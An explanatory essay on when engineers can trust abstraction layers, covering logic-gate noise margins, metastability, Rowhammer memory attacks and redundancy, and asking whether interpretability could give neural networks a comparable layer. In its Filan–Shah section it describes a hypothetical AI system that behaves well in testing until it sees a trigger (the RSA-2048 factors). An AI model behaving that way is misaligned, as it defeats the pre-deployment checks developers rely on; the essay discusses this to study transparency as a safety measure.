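# When Engineers Can Trust an Abstraction Layer, and Whether Neural Networks Contain One

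## What an abstraction layer is, and what explaining it from below means

An abstraction layer is a description of a system that leaves out lower-level detail and still predicts what its users need. Computers depend on a stack of many such layers. The author of a payroll program thinks about wages and tax bands and ignores the processor, whose designers thought about logic gates and mostly ignored the physics of silicon. Other branches of engineering use abstraction layers too. A structural engineer looks up the strength of a grade of steel in a table without considering its atoms.

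Neural networks, the trained programs behind current AI systems, come with no such description of their insides. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for one by studying the mechanisms inside trained networks, and safety is a large part of their motive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field, focusing on whether knowing how models work makes them safer. A developer who knew what each part of a network does might be able to make a safety argument before anyone uses the system. A safety argument is a structured case, with evidence, that a system will not cause a specified harm in a specified use. Whether the inside of a network could support such an argument is a question about abstraction layers, so it helps to start with the ones that work.

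### One addition, from transistor to program

Suppose the payroll program contains the line *total = wages + bonus*. Quite a lot has to go right underneath it.

The bottom layer of a processor consists of transistors, which act as switches. The voltage on one terminal of a transistor controls whether current can flow between two others. Even this description is a simplification, because the current rises smoothly with the voltage. The underlying physics involves electric fields and impurity atoms in a crystal, but circuit designers work from a few measured curves of current against voltage, without modeling the crystal.

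Four transistors make a NAND gate. Two sit in a row between the output and ground, and connect them only when both inputs are high. The other two sit side by side between the power supply and the output, and either one connects them when its input is low. The output is therefore low when both inputs are high, and high in every other case. A logic designer needs only that rule and a maximum delay. The designer can ignore the exact voltages because each gate accepts a wider band of voltages than it sends (the difference is the noise margin). The rule holds only if the supply voltage stays within a band, the chip does not get too hot, and the output does not drive too many other gates.

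Gates combine into adders. A textbook cell that adds two binary digits and a carry takes 28 transistors, and 64 such cells in a row add two 64-bit numbers. Real processors use faster arrangements, but people who write machine instructions don't need to know which. The instruction set, the list of operations that a processor carries out, describes addition by its effect on registers, which are named slots for numbers. An add instruction puts the sum of the numbers in two registers into a specified register. This description omits the adder and the way a modern processor works on many instructions at once, often out of order, with extra circuitry to make the results the same as if it had run them one at a time.

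At the top layer, the programmer sees three names and a plus sign, as in `a = b + c`. A compiler translates that line into machine instructions. If the language is C, the compiler must produce a program that does whatever the C standard prescribes for the line, but it can choose which registers and instructions to use.

A layer's *contract* is what it guarantees to deliver when its inputs and surroundings meet stated conditions. Its *operating range* is the set of conditions under which engineers know the contract holds. In C, for example, if the sum of two signed integers is too large for its type, the standard places no requirement on what the program does next. Compilers can therefore assume that such overflow never happens, and may delete a check for it that comes after the addition. The compiler has still kept its contract, because the program went outside the operating range.

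A *leak* occurs when lower-level detail changes what happens at the layer above in a way the contract rules out. Memory's contract is that a stored bit stays as it is until something writes to it. In 2014 researchers showed that many memory chips break this contract. Accessing one row of cells repeatedly and very fast disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can flip bits that the program never touched. This fault is called Rowhammer, and attackers can use it to take over a machine.

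A program that goes through a large table column by column can take several times as long as one that goes row by row, because of how the processor fetches memory. Strictly speaking, this isn't a leak, because the result is the same and the instruction set doesn't specify speed. But users can come to rely on things the contract doesn't cover, and they may then be unpleasantly surprised even though the contract holds.

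### Three ways of lacking an explanation

To explain a layer from below is to derive its behaviour from the parts and laws of the level beneath it. The account of the NAND gate above is a short example. Engineers often work without such an explanation, and in those cases "we cannot explain it from below" can mean at least three things.

A layer's user may be unable to explain it from below even though a specialist can. The standard for computer arithmetic requires a computed square root to be the representable number closest to the true root. Most programmers who call the square-root function could not show that their processor meets this requirement, but a numerical analyst can, by starting from the adder and the multiplier and bounding the error of each step.

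Saying that a layer can be explained from below may mean that a derivation is possible but nobody has carried it out. The equations for air flowing over a wing date from the nineteenth century. Solving them for a whole airliner at cruising speed, down to the smallest eddy, would take far more computation than anyone has, so designers use approximations and wind tunnels. The equations still show that flows around objects of the same shape behave alike when certain ratios match, such as the Reynolds number (speed times size times density, divided by viscosity). Engineers use this to judge when test results from a small model apply to the real aircraft.

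Or it may mean that nobody knows how to derive the behaviour. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites the steam engine as a precedent for deep learning, since the technology came first and helped to bring about thermodynamics. Early builders knew from experience which engines worked, but not the maximum efficiency an engine could reach or which quantities determined it.

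The difference matters most to someone who wants to go beyond the conditions already tested. A specialist can calculate how the square root will behave under new conditions. Nobody can calculate everything the wing will do, but engineers can use the equations to identify the tests that matter. An engine builder in 1750 had only the record of earlier engines and no principled way to tell which design changes would make that record useless.

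### What is inside a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results together with an offset, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The weights stay fixed after training. The y's, which the network computes along the way, are its *activations*, and they depend on the input.

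Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer of the network reads from this vector and adds to it, so each step has the form x → x + g(x), where g is the function the layer computes. Part of g brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and part of it is a block of neurons like the one above. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion weights, 96 layers, and a residual stream of 12,288 numbers per token. These layers are stages of a calculation rather than abstraction layers, because going from one to the next doesn't hide or simplify anything.

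The weights start out random and are adjusted by training. A training program runs the network on examples, measures the error (the *loss*, L), and calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. It then moves all the weights, θ, a small step in that direction: θ → θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this a very large number of times. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity.

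Even so, nobody decides what a given neuron is for. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that developers need only design the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. An engineer placed the NAND gate's four transistors and could explain why, but nobody arranged the parts of a trained network in this way, and its methods are often not the ones a person would have picked. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, and a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A processor would do this with an adder and carries, but the network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, in effect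 turning the numbers into angles and combining them. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

Chris Olah, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a program without its source code. In his June 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the weights correspond to the program's binary file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory. Olah argues that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so no amount of testing can cover it. Programmers face the same problem and still understand programs, because code is a compact description that holds for every input. A network's weights are also a finite description, and could be used the same way if someone could read them. But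 a reverse engineer has to work out how memory divides into variables before the instructions make sense. For a network, that means splitting the activations into pieces that a person can understand one at a time.

Those pieces are *features*. The usual working definition of a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents as a direction in activation space. Olah concedes that a satisfying definition is hard to find. If a feature has to be a property that people can name, the definition excludes properties that the network represents but people haven't identified. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation can be divided into, but admits that this is fuzzier.

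Some neurons stand for one feature, but many respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. In two dimensions, only two directions can be exactly perpendicular, but five features can share the plane if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features then interfere with each other because their directions are only 72 degrees apart. When one feature is fully on, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of zero. Thousands of dimensions have room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions, with only slight interference between each pair, and the arrangement works well as long as few features are active at once.

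A *circuit* is a set of features and the connections between them that carries out an identifiable computation. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes circuits both as features linked by weights and as the smallest subgraphs of a network responsible for a given task. If features are like a program's variables, circuits are like the routines that use them.

Neural networks are therefore unusual among systems that people cannot explain. Anyone with the weights and enough patience can derive a single output from below, since it is only arithmetic. But nobody yet has a general method for deriving how a network will behave across untried inputs.

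### Filan and Shah on the laptop

In March 2020, two AI safety researchers argued about this point in a comment thread. One of them, Daniel Filan, then a PhD student working on transparency, had written a post called *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (Filan, 2020) about how to keep dangerous AI systems from being deployed. He wanted developers to be able to tell, before deployment, whether a system could cause human extinction and whether it might try. Testing would not settle that, because training cannot reproduce every situation in the real world. One of Filan's examples is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody knew. A system trained in 2020 could not see the factors during training but might see them later, and one could imagine a system that behaves well only until it sees them. Filan therefore wanted *mechanistic* transparency, an understanding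 of the system's internal structure that would hold for any input.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read newsletter on AI alignment, agreed that analysing networks was worthwhile but thought this goal far too ambitious. Despite years of training in computer science, Shah did not understand mechanistically how a laptop works, even though people had designed laptops to be understandable and written good textbooks about them, neither of which was true of networks. Shah also expected the abstractions that researchers build on top of a network to be leaky, and the leaks to hide problems. Shah roughly estimated that people had spent ten person-years, or about $2.5 million, on understanding a single image classifier, while training one cost around $50. Shah granted that there were reasons to bring that ratio down. Filan replied that training costs also rise faster than network size, so the work of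 understanding could grow somewhat faster than the network and still keep pace with the cost of training.

Filan answered that a system need only be transparent to its developers, and that laptops were, as far as Filan knew. Shah would be "shocked" if the way a laptop loads a website were transparent to anyone down to the logic gates. Filan clarified that transparency required only an understanding of the intermediate subsystems and how they combine. That understanding had to be "pretty complete" but probably not totally so. Filan wrote that in a laptop "you can just model a uniform random error rate" and be basically right, and that there should be something analogous for neural networks.

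Shah then dropped the example and, when asked directly, agreed that laptops are transparent enough, in Filan's sense, to the companies that make them. The two had been using different standards. Shah's website example concerns a derivation that specialists could carry out piece by piece but that nobody has ever put together in full, and Filan's standard did not require the complete derivation.

The disagreement about networks remained. Another commenter objected that people do understand laptops mechanistically, component by component, because they built up the knowledge over years of development. Shah replied that the comparison fits a team that builds small network modules, understands them, and combines them into larger ones, though such a team would probably fall behind competitors who train everything at once. But Shah had understood Filan to be proposing to train a whole network in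 a way that encourages modular structure, then work out what the modules do. Shah said this was more like having to understand a laptop that "fell out of the sky one day" before anyone had made one.

Filan proposed to address the worry about leaks by retraining any module that did not quite match its description until it matched better. If developers retrained the modules separately, he hoped the remaining errors would be uncorrelated and would make the system somewhat worse at its job rather than cause a catastrophe. Shah doubted this would work, guessing that abstractions leak because no good leak-free ones exist. Filan himself considered it an open question whether mechanistic transparency was achievable at all.

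Suppose researchers have described the parts of a network, and their description gets the activations nearly right. A developer can allow for the remaining errors much as a chip designer allows for a stray flipped bit if the errors are small, independent between parts, and no worse on the inputs that matter most. An average error rate does not establish any of these conditions. Rowhammer violates the assumption of uniform random error even in a laptop, because an attacker chooses the memory accesses that cause the flips. Similarly, a system that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048 would have a tiny error rate on any ordinary set of tests, but all of its errors would occur on the input that matters most.

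Laptops have low error rates because engineers designed them so that small disturbances die out before they reach the layer above. Nobody designed the inside of a trained network to do this. Does training produce something similar anyway? If not, could developers train for it?

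## How logic gates stop small errors from adding up

No two transistors on a chip are exactly alike, and the voltages between them are never exactly right. Yet a processor with billions of transistors can run for days without a single bit error. Engineers achieve this by carefully choosing which voltages count as 0 and which count as 1.

### A chain of copying blocks

*The Digital Abstraction*, a lecture from an introductory MIT OpenCourseWare course on computer design, uses the example of a black-and-white image sent through a chain of simple blocks. A voltage represents each point's brightness, from 0 V for black to 1 V for white, with greys in between. A copying block outputs the voltage it receives, and an inverting block turns V into 1 − V. With an even number of inverting blocks, the final image should match the original, but it comes out slightly blurred.

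Given V, a real copying block puts out V + ε, where ε is a small error that varies with manufacturing and temperature. Better components would make ε smaller but never zero. V + ε is also a valid voltage, the correct one for a slightly lighter grey, so no later block can detect the error and repair it. The errors build up along the chain, so "this block copies its input" is fairly accurate for one block but not for a hundred in a row. Predicting the final picture would require a theory of every block's imperfections.

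### Two ranges, then four limits

To keep small errors from adding up, digital circuits give up most of the information a wire could carry. Each wire's voltage represents only 0 or 1, so a designer who wants 256 shades of grey uses eight wires.

In the simplest scheme, voltages below a single threshold mean 0 and voltages above it mean 1. Telling the two apart near the threshold takes precise circuits, which are slow and expensive. Designers therefore use two thresholds with a *forbidden zone* between them. A gate that receives a voltage in this zone may treat it as 0 or 1, or output something in between, and its response can vary from one time to the next. This makes gates cheap to build, because the reference voltage that separates 0 from 1 can sit anywhere in the forbidden zone, and resistors accurate to only 10% are good enough to set it.

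These limits don't yet allow for noise. Suppose a gate sends a 0 at a voltage just inside the limit, and a little noise on the wire pushes the voltage into the forbidden zone. The sending gate has met its specification, but the receiving gate's output is no longer guaranteed. Designers therefore set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs, which takes four limits in all. The voltages below are for TTL, a family of logic chips from the 1960s.

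| Limit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V_OL | highest voltage a gate may send as a 0 | 0.4 V |
| V_IL | highest voltage a gate must accept as a 0 | 0.8 V |
| V_IH | lowest voltage a gate must accept as a 1 | 2.0 V |
| V_OH | lowest voltage a gate may send as a 1 | 2.4 V |

The *noise margins* are the gaps between what a gate may send and what the next gate must accept:

low margin = V_IL − V_OL = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 V

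high margin = V_OH − V_IH = 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 V

Suppose a gate outputs 0.4 V, the highest voltage permitted for a 0, and the wire adds 0.3 V of noise. The next gate must still treat the resulting 0.7 V as a 0, and if its own output should be 0, that output must be 0.4 V or lower. This process is called *restoration*. Each gate pushes a slightly wrong signal back towards its ideal value, so errors do not add up. The gate can do this because it connects its output to the power supply or to ground instead of passing on the voltage it received.

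To restore a signal, a gate must amplify changes between the valid input ranges and shrink them within those ranges. In a gate that simply repeats its input, the output must climb from at most 0.4 V to at least 2.4 V as the input rises from 0.8 to 2.0 V. The output therefore changes by at least 2.0 V while the input changes by 1.2 V, so the ratio of the two changes, called the *gain*, averages at least 1.67. Whenever both margins are positive, the gain has to exceed 1 somewhere between the valid ranges. Inputs from 0 to 0.8 V must produce outputs from 0 to 0.4 V, so the gain there averages at most one half, and errors shrink. Transistors can produce this varying gain, but a circuit of only resistors, capacitors and inductors cannot, because its gain does not depend on the size of the signal. A transformer's residual stream has no agreed valid ranges, so any restoration there would have to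 come from training.

A device can fail to meet a set of voltage limits even when those limits provide wide margins. A worked problem from MIT OpenCourseWare checks one inverter against three sets of limits, all with margins of 0.3 V. The first set requires a high output of at least 4.9 V when the input is below 0.4 V, and the inverter passes because it puts out 5 V. Another requires at least 4.4 V over a wider range of low inputs, and the inverter fails because its output can drop to 4 V. It passes the remaining set, which requires only 3.9 V. Engineers therefore have to compare the limits with the device's measured behaviour, in practice across its full operating range of temperatures and supply voltages.

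### The static discipline

The core of what digital designers call the *static discipline* is that valid inputs give valid outputs. The full version in the MIT lecture has four requirements: the device's inputs meet the agreed limits, its outputs meet them too, a table lists the correct output for every combination of inputs, and the device has a stated maximum delay between valid inputs and a valid output.

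Designers then follow three wiring rules. They build only from devices that obey the discipline, connect each input to exactly one source, and make no loops. Any circuit built this way also obeys the discipline. Gates fed only from outside the circuit receive valid inputs, so they produce valid outputs within their stated delays. Those outputs are valid inputs for the next gates. Because there are no loops, the same reasoning applies to every gate in turn, however many gates a signal has already passed through. It also gives the table for the whole circuit and its maximum delay, which is the longest total delay along any path. The finished circuit can then serve as a single part in a bigger one.

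Suppose each stage of a circuit adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 V. In an analog chain, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of stages, so after 100 stages it is 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 V. Even if the designer reads the final voltage only as a 0 or a 1, with a margin of 0.4 V, the noise exceeds that margin about 21% of the time. With restoring gates, each gate has to withstand only the noise from one stage. The 0.4 V margin is then eight standard deviations, and the probability of exceeding it is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per gate. For all 100 gates together, the chance of an error is about one in 16 trillion.

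Gates compose almost without limit, but the chance of error still grows in proportion to the number of gates. At eight standard deviations, a billion gates each switching a billion times a second would make about 600 errors a second. Real chips do much better, partly because truly random noise is far smaller than 0.05 V. *Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) puts thermal noise at a millivolt or less. The error rate is also very sensitive to the margin and the noise. Widening the margin from 0.4 to 0.5 V would cut the error rate by a factor of about 80 million. Doubling the noise at the 0.4 V margin would raise it by a factor of about 50 billion, so a margin that seems comfortable can be inadequate if the noise estimate is too low.

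Much of the noise on a chip comes from the chip's own activity rather than from random effects. Signals on one wire disturb the wire beside it, and the supply voltage dips when many gates switch together. Some of this noise grows with the size of the voltage swing, according to the UMBC lecture notes *Digital Abstraction and Noise*. Raising all the voltages would not help against it, so engineers measure the margin as a fraction of the swing. In the example above, that is 0.4 V out of 2.0 V, or 20%.

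A noise margin is a kind of *guard band*, slack deliberately left between normal operation and the point of failure. Edlund, in *Engineering Reliable Digital Interfaces*, gives the example of a sixteen-foot truck passing under a bridge with seventeen feet of clearance. The margin appears to be one foot, but the truck's height depends on its tyres, which vary with load, inflation and temperature. An engineer has to find every such variation, quantify it, and subtract it from the apparent margin. Edlund, who worked on signal quality at IBM, calls predicting the margins across all future conditions the "Holy Grail" of engineering. In one of the book's cautionary tales, a fast data line runs beside a slow clock line on a circuit board. A visiting veteran suspects that the fast line will corrupt the clock, but nobody can check in time because the clock chip's datasheet omits how quickly its signal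 changes. The board goes to the manufacturer anyway.

### Guard bands in time

The static discipline covers voltages once they have settled, so a processor must also read them at the right time. It stores bits in *flip-flops*, circuits that copy their input at each tick of a clock and hold the value until the next tick. Each flip-flop contains a loop of two inverters, each driving the other, with one stable state for 0 and another for 1. To settle cleanly, the loop needs an input that stays constant for a short time before the tick, the *setup time*, and a short time after it, the *hold time*.

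Where all the flip-flops share a clock, designers can guarantee this. They add the setup time to the longest possible delay through the sending flip-flop and the logic after it, then choose a clock period longer than the total. If the total is 900 picoseconds and the period is 1,000, the remaining 100 picoseconds are a guard band against heat, a low supply voltage and ageing. Designers check the hold time in a similar way, using the shortest possible delays.

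A keypress, a network packet, or a signal from a part of the chip with a different clock can arrive at any moment. Sooner or later one of them changes right at the tick and leaves the loop balanced between its two states, with both inverters near half voltage. Engineers call this condition *metastability*. The UMBC notes compare it to a ball balanced on top of a hill. The slightest push sends the ball down one side, but nobody can predict which side or how soon.

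Ginosar works out how long it lasts. Near the balance point the inverters act as amplifiers, so the voltage difference V between the two sides of the loop grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dV/dt = V/τ, which gives V(t) = V₀ e^(t/τ)

Here V₀ is the starting difference and τ is a time constant that depends on the inverters' gain and on how much charge they must move. The loop takes τ ln(V₁/V₀) to reach a valid level V₁, which can be arbitrarily long because V₀ can be arbitrarily close to zero. The probability that the loop still has not reached a valid level after a time t is e^(−t/τ).

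No cleverer circuit removes the problem. If the input changes early enough, the flip-flop stores the new value, and if it changes late enough, the old one. The voltage after any fixed wait varies continuously with the moment of the change, so some moment in between must produce a voltage in between. Designers can only wait longer and make failure less likely. Ginosar's formula gives the mean time between failures (MTBF), where T₀ is the width of the dangerous window around each tick:

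MTBF = e^(t/τ) / (T₀ × clock rate × data rate)

Suppose τ and T₀ are both 50 picoseconds, the clock runs at 1 GHz, and the data changes 100 million times a second. The flip-flop then becomes metastable 5 million times a second. How often this causes a failure depends on the time it has to settle:

| Settling time | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 0.5 ns | 4 milliseconds |
| 1 ns | 97 seconds |
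| 1.5 ns | 25 days |
| 2 ns | about 1,500 years |

Engineers usually gain time by adding a second flip-flop, which samples the first a clock cycle later. The rest of the chip then almost always receives a clean 0 or 1, although the change may arrive a cycle late. The pair is called a synchroniser.

These figures hold only within an operating range. For a synchroniser on a fairly modern chip, with one nanosecond to settle, Ginosar calculates 4 × 10²⁹ years between failures. A low supply voltage and a high temperature can make both τ and the dangerous window ten times larger, which cuts the time between failures to a minute or two, even with much slower data. Using four flip-flops in a row raises it to about 1,000 years. Failure rates add up across a chip, as the University of Washington's *Calculating probability of failure* points out, so 1,000 synchronisers, each averaging 1,500 years between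 failures, will together produce a failure about every 18 months.

Ginosar also describes an interplanetary spacecraft that ran for a year in full system tests without a glitch before its power supply burned out. Two synchronisers had been sampling the same signal in parallel, and one settled on 1 while the other settled on 0. The contradiction switched on too many units at once. This can happen even when each synchroniser delivers a valid bit, because neither is guaranteed to agree with the other. The design mistake went undetected for a year because the event that exposed it was rare.

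The MTBF formula also assumes that changes in the data fall evenly across the clock cycle. Kinniment (2009) warns in lecture slides that inputs can be "malicious", meaning they cause metastability every time. A signal whose timing follows the clock could do this by accident. People have learned to do something similar on purpose in computer memory.

### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, also restores its signals. Each cell stores a bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes each row of cells every 32 or 64 milliseconds. It reads the weakened charge as a 0 or a 1 and writes that value back at full strength. Ordinarily, the charge leaks slowly enough that the bit can still be read correctly at the next refresh.

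Rowhammer uses up this margin between refreshes by opening the same row repeatedly, since each opening slightly disturbs the charge in the rows next to it. Ordinary programs seldom open a row often enough to flip a bit, but an attacker's program can. *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) reports that the minimum number of openings needed to flip a bit was about 140,000 in 2014 and 4,800 in 2020, though the 2020 figure counts openings of each of two rows, one on either side of the row being disturbed. For current DDR5 memory, it is between 5,000 and 12,000. A program can open rows in one bank (a section of the chip) up to 620,000 times in the 32 milliseconds between refreshes.

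The hundred-stage chain helps explain why margins set for ordinary noise fail here. Independent errors partly cancel, so 100 errors of 0.05 V typically add up to 0.5 V. If an attacker can make them all push in the same direction, they add up to 5 V. With 10,000 errors, the aligned total is 100 times the typical random total. The eight-sigma calculation is valid only if the noise is independent of the data, but an attacker can choose the data and repeat, as often as they like, a pattern of accesses that would almost never occur by chance.

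Margins based on the worst case avoid this weakness. A designer who assumes that every neighbouring wire switches at once, in the most harmful direction, allows for deliberately chosen inputs as well as accidental ones. The designs of the memory chips that failed in 2014 evidently did not allow for how often a program might open a neighbouring row.

### Defending memory against chosen inputs

Many chips try to prevent these flips by using a small number of counters to detect rows that a program opens unusually often, then refreshing their neighbours early. An attacker who understands how a chip picks the rows to count can design accesses that avoid detection, as researchers at ETH Zurich and Google did with SK Hynix DDR5 memory in an attack named Phoenix. The attack gained full control of an ordinary PC in as little as 109 seconds, SecurityWeek reported, and tripling the refresh rate stopped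 it but reduced performance by 8.4%. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that University of Toronto researchers also bypassed error-correcting memory, which uses extra bits to repair some flips, on a workstation graphics card.

Some of these defences are now reaching home computers. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reported in October that new AMD firmware turns on a more conservative refresh mode by default, which can slow the memory and make hand-tuned systems unstable. Antipov noted that nobody has confirmed a Rowhammer attack outside the laboratory, so the danger to home users still looks limited. It is greater in data centres, where strangers' programs share the same memory.

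A more principled defence counts every opening of every row. JEDEC, the memory industry's standards body, added this method, called Per Row Activation Counting (PRAC), to the DDR5 standard in April 2024, according to *ARTA* (2026). When a row's count reaches a set limit, the chip raises an alert, and the processor's memory controller pauses so that the chip can refresh the rows at risk. *Loaded Dice* (2026) puts each pause at 350 nanoseconds, during which the whole memory channel stops. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes PRAC as a reliable way to address Rowhammer, but adds that the DDR5 systems then in use did not support it. Taneja and Qureshi estimate that PRAC slows a computer by about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking it. *JENGA* (2026) explains that an attacker's program can also trigger the pauses deliberately to stall the memory, which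 is a serious problem for a system that has to respond by a deadline.

Counting only works if the limit is low enough, and the true threshold is hard to measure. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Read Disturbance*, repeatedly measured the same rows on 164 memory chips. A row's threshold drifted unpredictably, in the worst case by a factor of 3.5. The lowest value for one row appeared only after 94,467 measurements, and measuring every row in a single bank that many times would take about 29 days. Manufacturers can leave a guard band below the lowest value they have seen, but this reduces performance. In one defence that Olgun and colleagues simulated, a 10% guard band reduced performance by 5.9%, and a 50% guard band reduced it by 45%. They could not guarantee that even a large guard band combined with error correction would prevent every flip.

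In *HARE*, Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) simulated a million systems that measure the threshold once and then rely on that value. In 99.9% of them, memory had an error that its built-in correction could not repair, after 8.5 minutes on average. To make such errors negligible, the simulated systems had to act at half the measured threshold. Bostancı and colleagues propose to keep measuring the threshold while the computer runs. With a 20% guard band, this cut the probability of an uncorrectable error from 66.8% to 0.67%.

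Part of the difficulty is that nobody had fully explained read disturbance in terms of the underlying physics. Mutlu (2026), in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, finds that existing physical models disagree with measurements on basics such as how many bits flip and in which direction, and offers new simulations that match the measurements better. Without a trusted model, engineers have to set the guard band from measurements, and the next measurement may be lower.

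A defence can fail even when its parts are sound. Microsoft built a defence called Sigries into its Azure Cobalt 200 data-centre processor. Sigries normally tracks the busiest rows with a small set of counters. If too many rows become busy for the counters to track, it switches to refreshing the neighbours of randomly chosen rows. Each mode is secure on its own if every row starts with no earlier openings, but a row can carry over hundreds of openings when Sigries switches modes. Its designers had treated the switch into random refreshing as briefly vulnerable and the switch back as always safe. Taneja and Qureshi, who had to infer some of the settings, found that the switch back is also unsafe. They estimate that an attack that moves between sections of memory would succeed in about one second, compared with 13 years if the defence used random refreshing throughout. They propose a replacement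 that configures the two modes together, so that openings carried over from one still count against the limit in the other.

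## How redundancy makes reliable systems from unreliable parts

Restoration repairs a voltage that is slightly off, but it cannot fix the error when a gate outputs a clean 0 instead of a 1, because that 0 is indistinguishable from a correct one. Engineers guard against such errors with redundancy, meaning extra parts or bits that a system would not need if nothing failed.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* whether a machine could be more reliable than its components. The question was practical because computers then ran on thousands of vacuum tubes. He presented the work as lectures in 1952 and published it in 1956.

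### Majority votes and faulty voters

Suppose a part gives the wrong answer with probability p. Build three of them, give all three the same input, and take the majority answer. If the parts fail independently, the majority is wrong when exactly two are wrong or when all three are:

p′ = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

A part that fails 1% of the time becomes a trio that fails about 0.03% of the time.

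But the voter is also a part, and it can fail too. If it reports the opposite of the majority with probability e, then

p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

When p and e are both 1%, the result is 1.03%, slightly worse than a single part with no voter. For a single operation, tripling a part helps only if the voter is clearly more reliable than the part.

Voting is more useful in long computations, where uncorrected errors accumulate. Von Neumann's example is a memory loop that recirculates a bit and has a small probability of flipping it on each cycle. If that probability is 1%, the bit is correct only 57% of the time after 100 cycles, not much better than chance.

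To see when repeated voting prevents this, write p as ½ − d, where d is the advantage over a coin toss. The formula with the faulty voter becomes

d′ = (1 − 2e)(1.5d − 2d³)

When d is small, the vote multiplies it by 1.5 and the voter's own errors multiply it by 1 − 2e. The product exceeds 1 only if e is below 1/6. Under that threshold, the error settles at a steady level however many rounds of voting follow. At or above it, the advantage shrinks in every round, until the output has nothing to do with the input. (Restoration in gates has a similar condition, since the gain must exceed 1 somewhere.)

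| Voter's error rate | Error rate after many rounds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 8% | 10.7% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16.7% or more | 50% |

A cleverer circuit cannot get around limits like this. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) studies formulas, circuits where each gate's output goes to only one place. If two-input gates fail independently at least 8.856% of the time, no formula built from them can compute arbitrary functions reliably, even from perfect inputs. For three-input gates the exact limit is 1/6, the same as in von Neumann's simple argument.

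Even below the threshold, redundancy can require an impractical number of parts. The formula assumes that the three inputs to a voter fail independently, so they cannot share any earlier parts. Each input needs its own three predecessors, and so on back to the start, which triples the hardware with every step. Von Neumann calculated that a computation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he estimated was somewhat more than the number of electrons in the universe. This construction also needs parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time, because errors add up in the gates that compute rather than vote.

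Von Neumann's better scheme carries each bit on a bundle of wires. The bundle counts as a 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and brings a bundle whose wires nearly all agree closer to full agreement. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction in about 3% of operations, and bundles of 10,000 in a few out of ten billion. A machine with 2,500 tubes, each switching every five microseconds, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to average one error every eight hours. Von Neumann considered this impractical with the components of the time, though not with some future technology.

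### How a Hamming code finds the wrong bit

Protecting bits that only need to be stored or sent takes much less redundancy. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published the standard method in 1950. Its smallest useful version protects four data bits with three check bits.

Number the seven positions from 1 to 7. Positions 1, 2 and 4 hold the check bits. Each check covers a group of positions, and the sender sets its check bit so that the group contains an even number of 1s:

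- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Suppose the data bits are 1, 0, 1, 1, and the bit in position 6 flips after the sender has encoded them:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Received | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The receiver counts the 1s in each group. Check 1 passes because its group has two, an even number. Checks 2 and 4 fail because their groups have three and one, which are odd. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the wrong bit. This works for every position because each belongs to a different combination of groups.

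The code works only if at most one bit has flipped. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the receiver flips position 5, which was correct. The result has three wrong bits and passes every check. Error-correcting memory therefore usually adds one more check bit over the whole word, so that it can repair any single flip and detect any double flip. For 64 bits of data this takes eight check bits, or 12.5% extra storage, compared with 200% for storing three copies.

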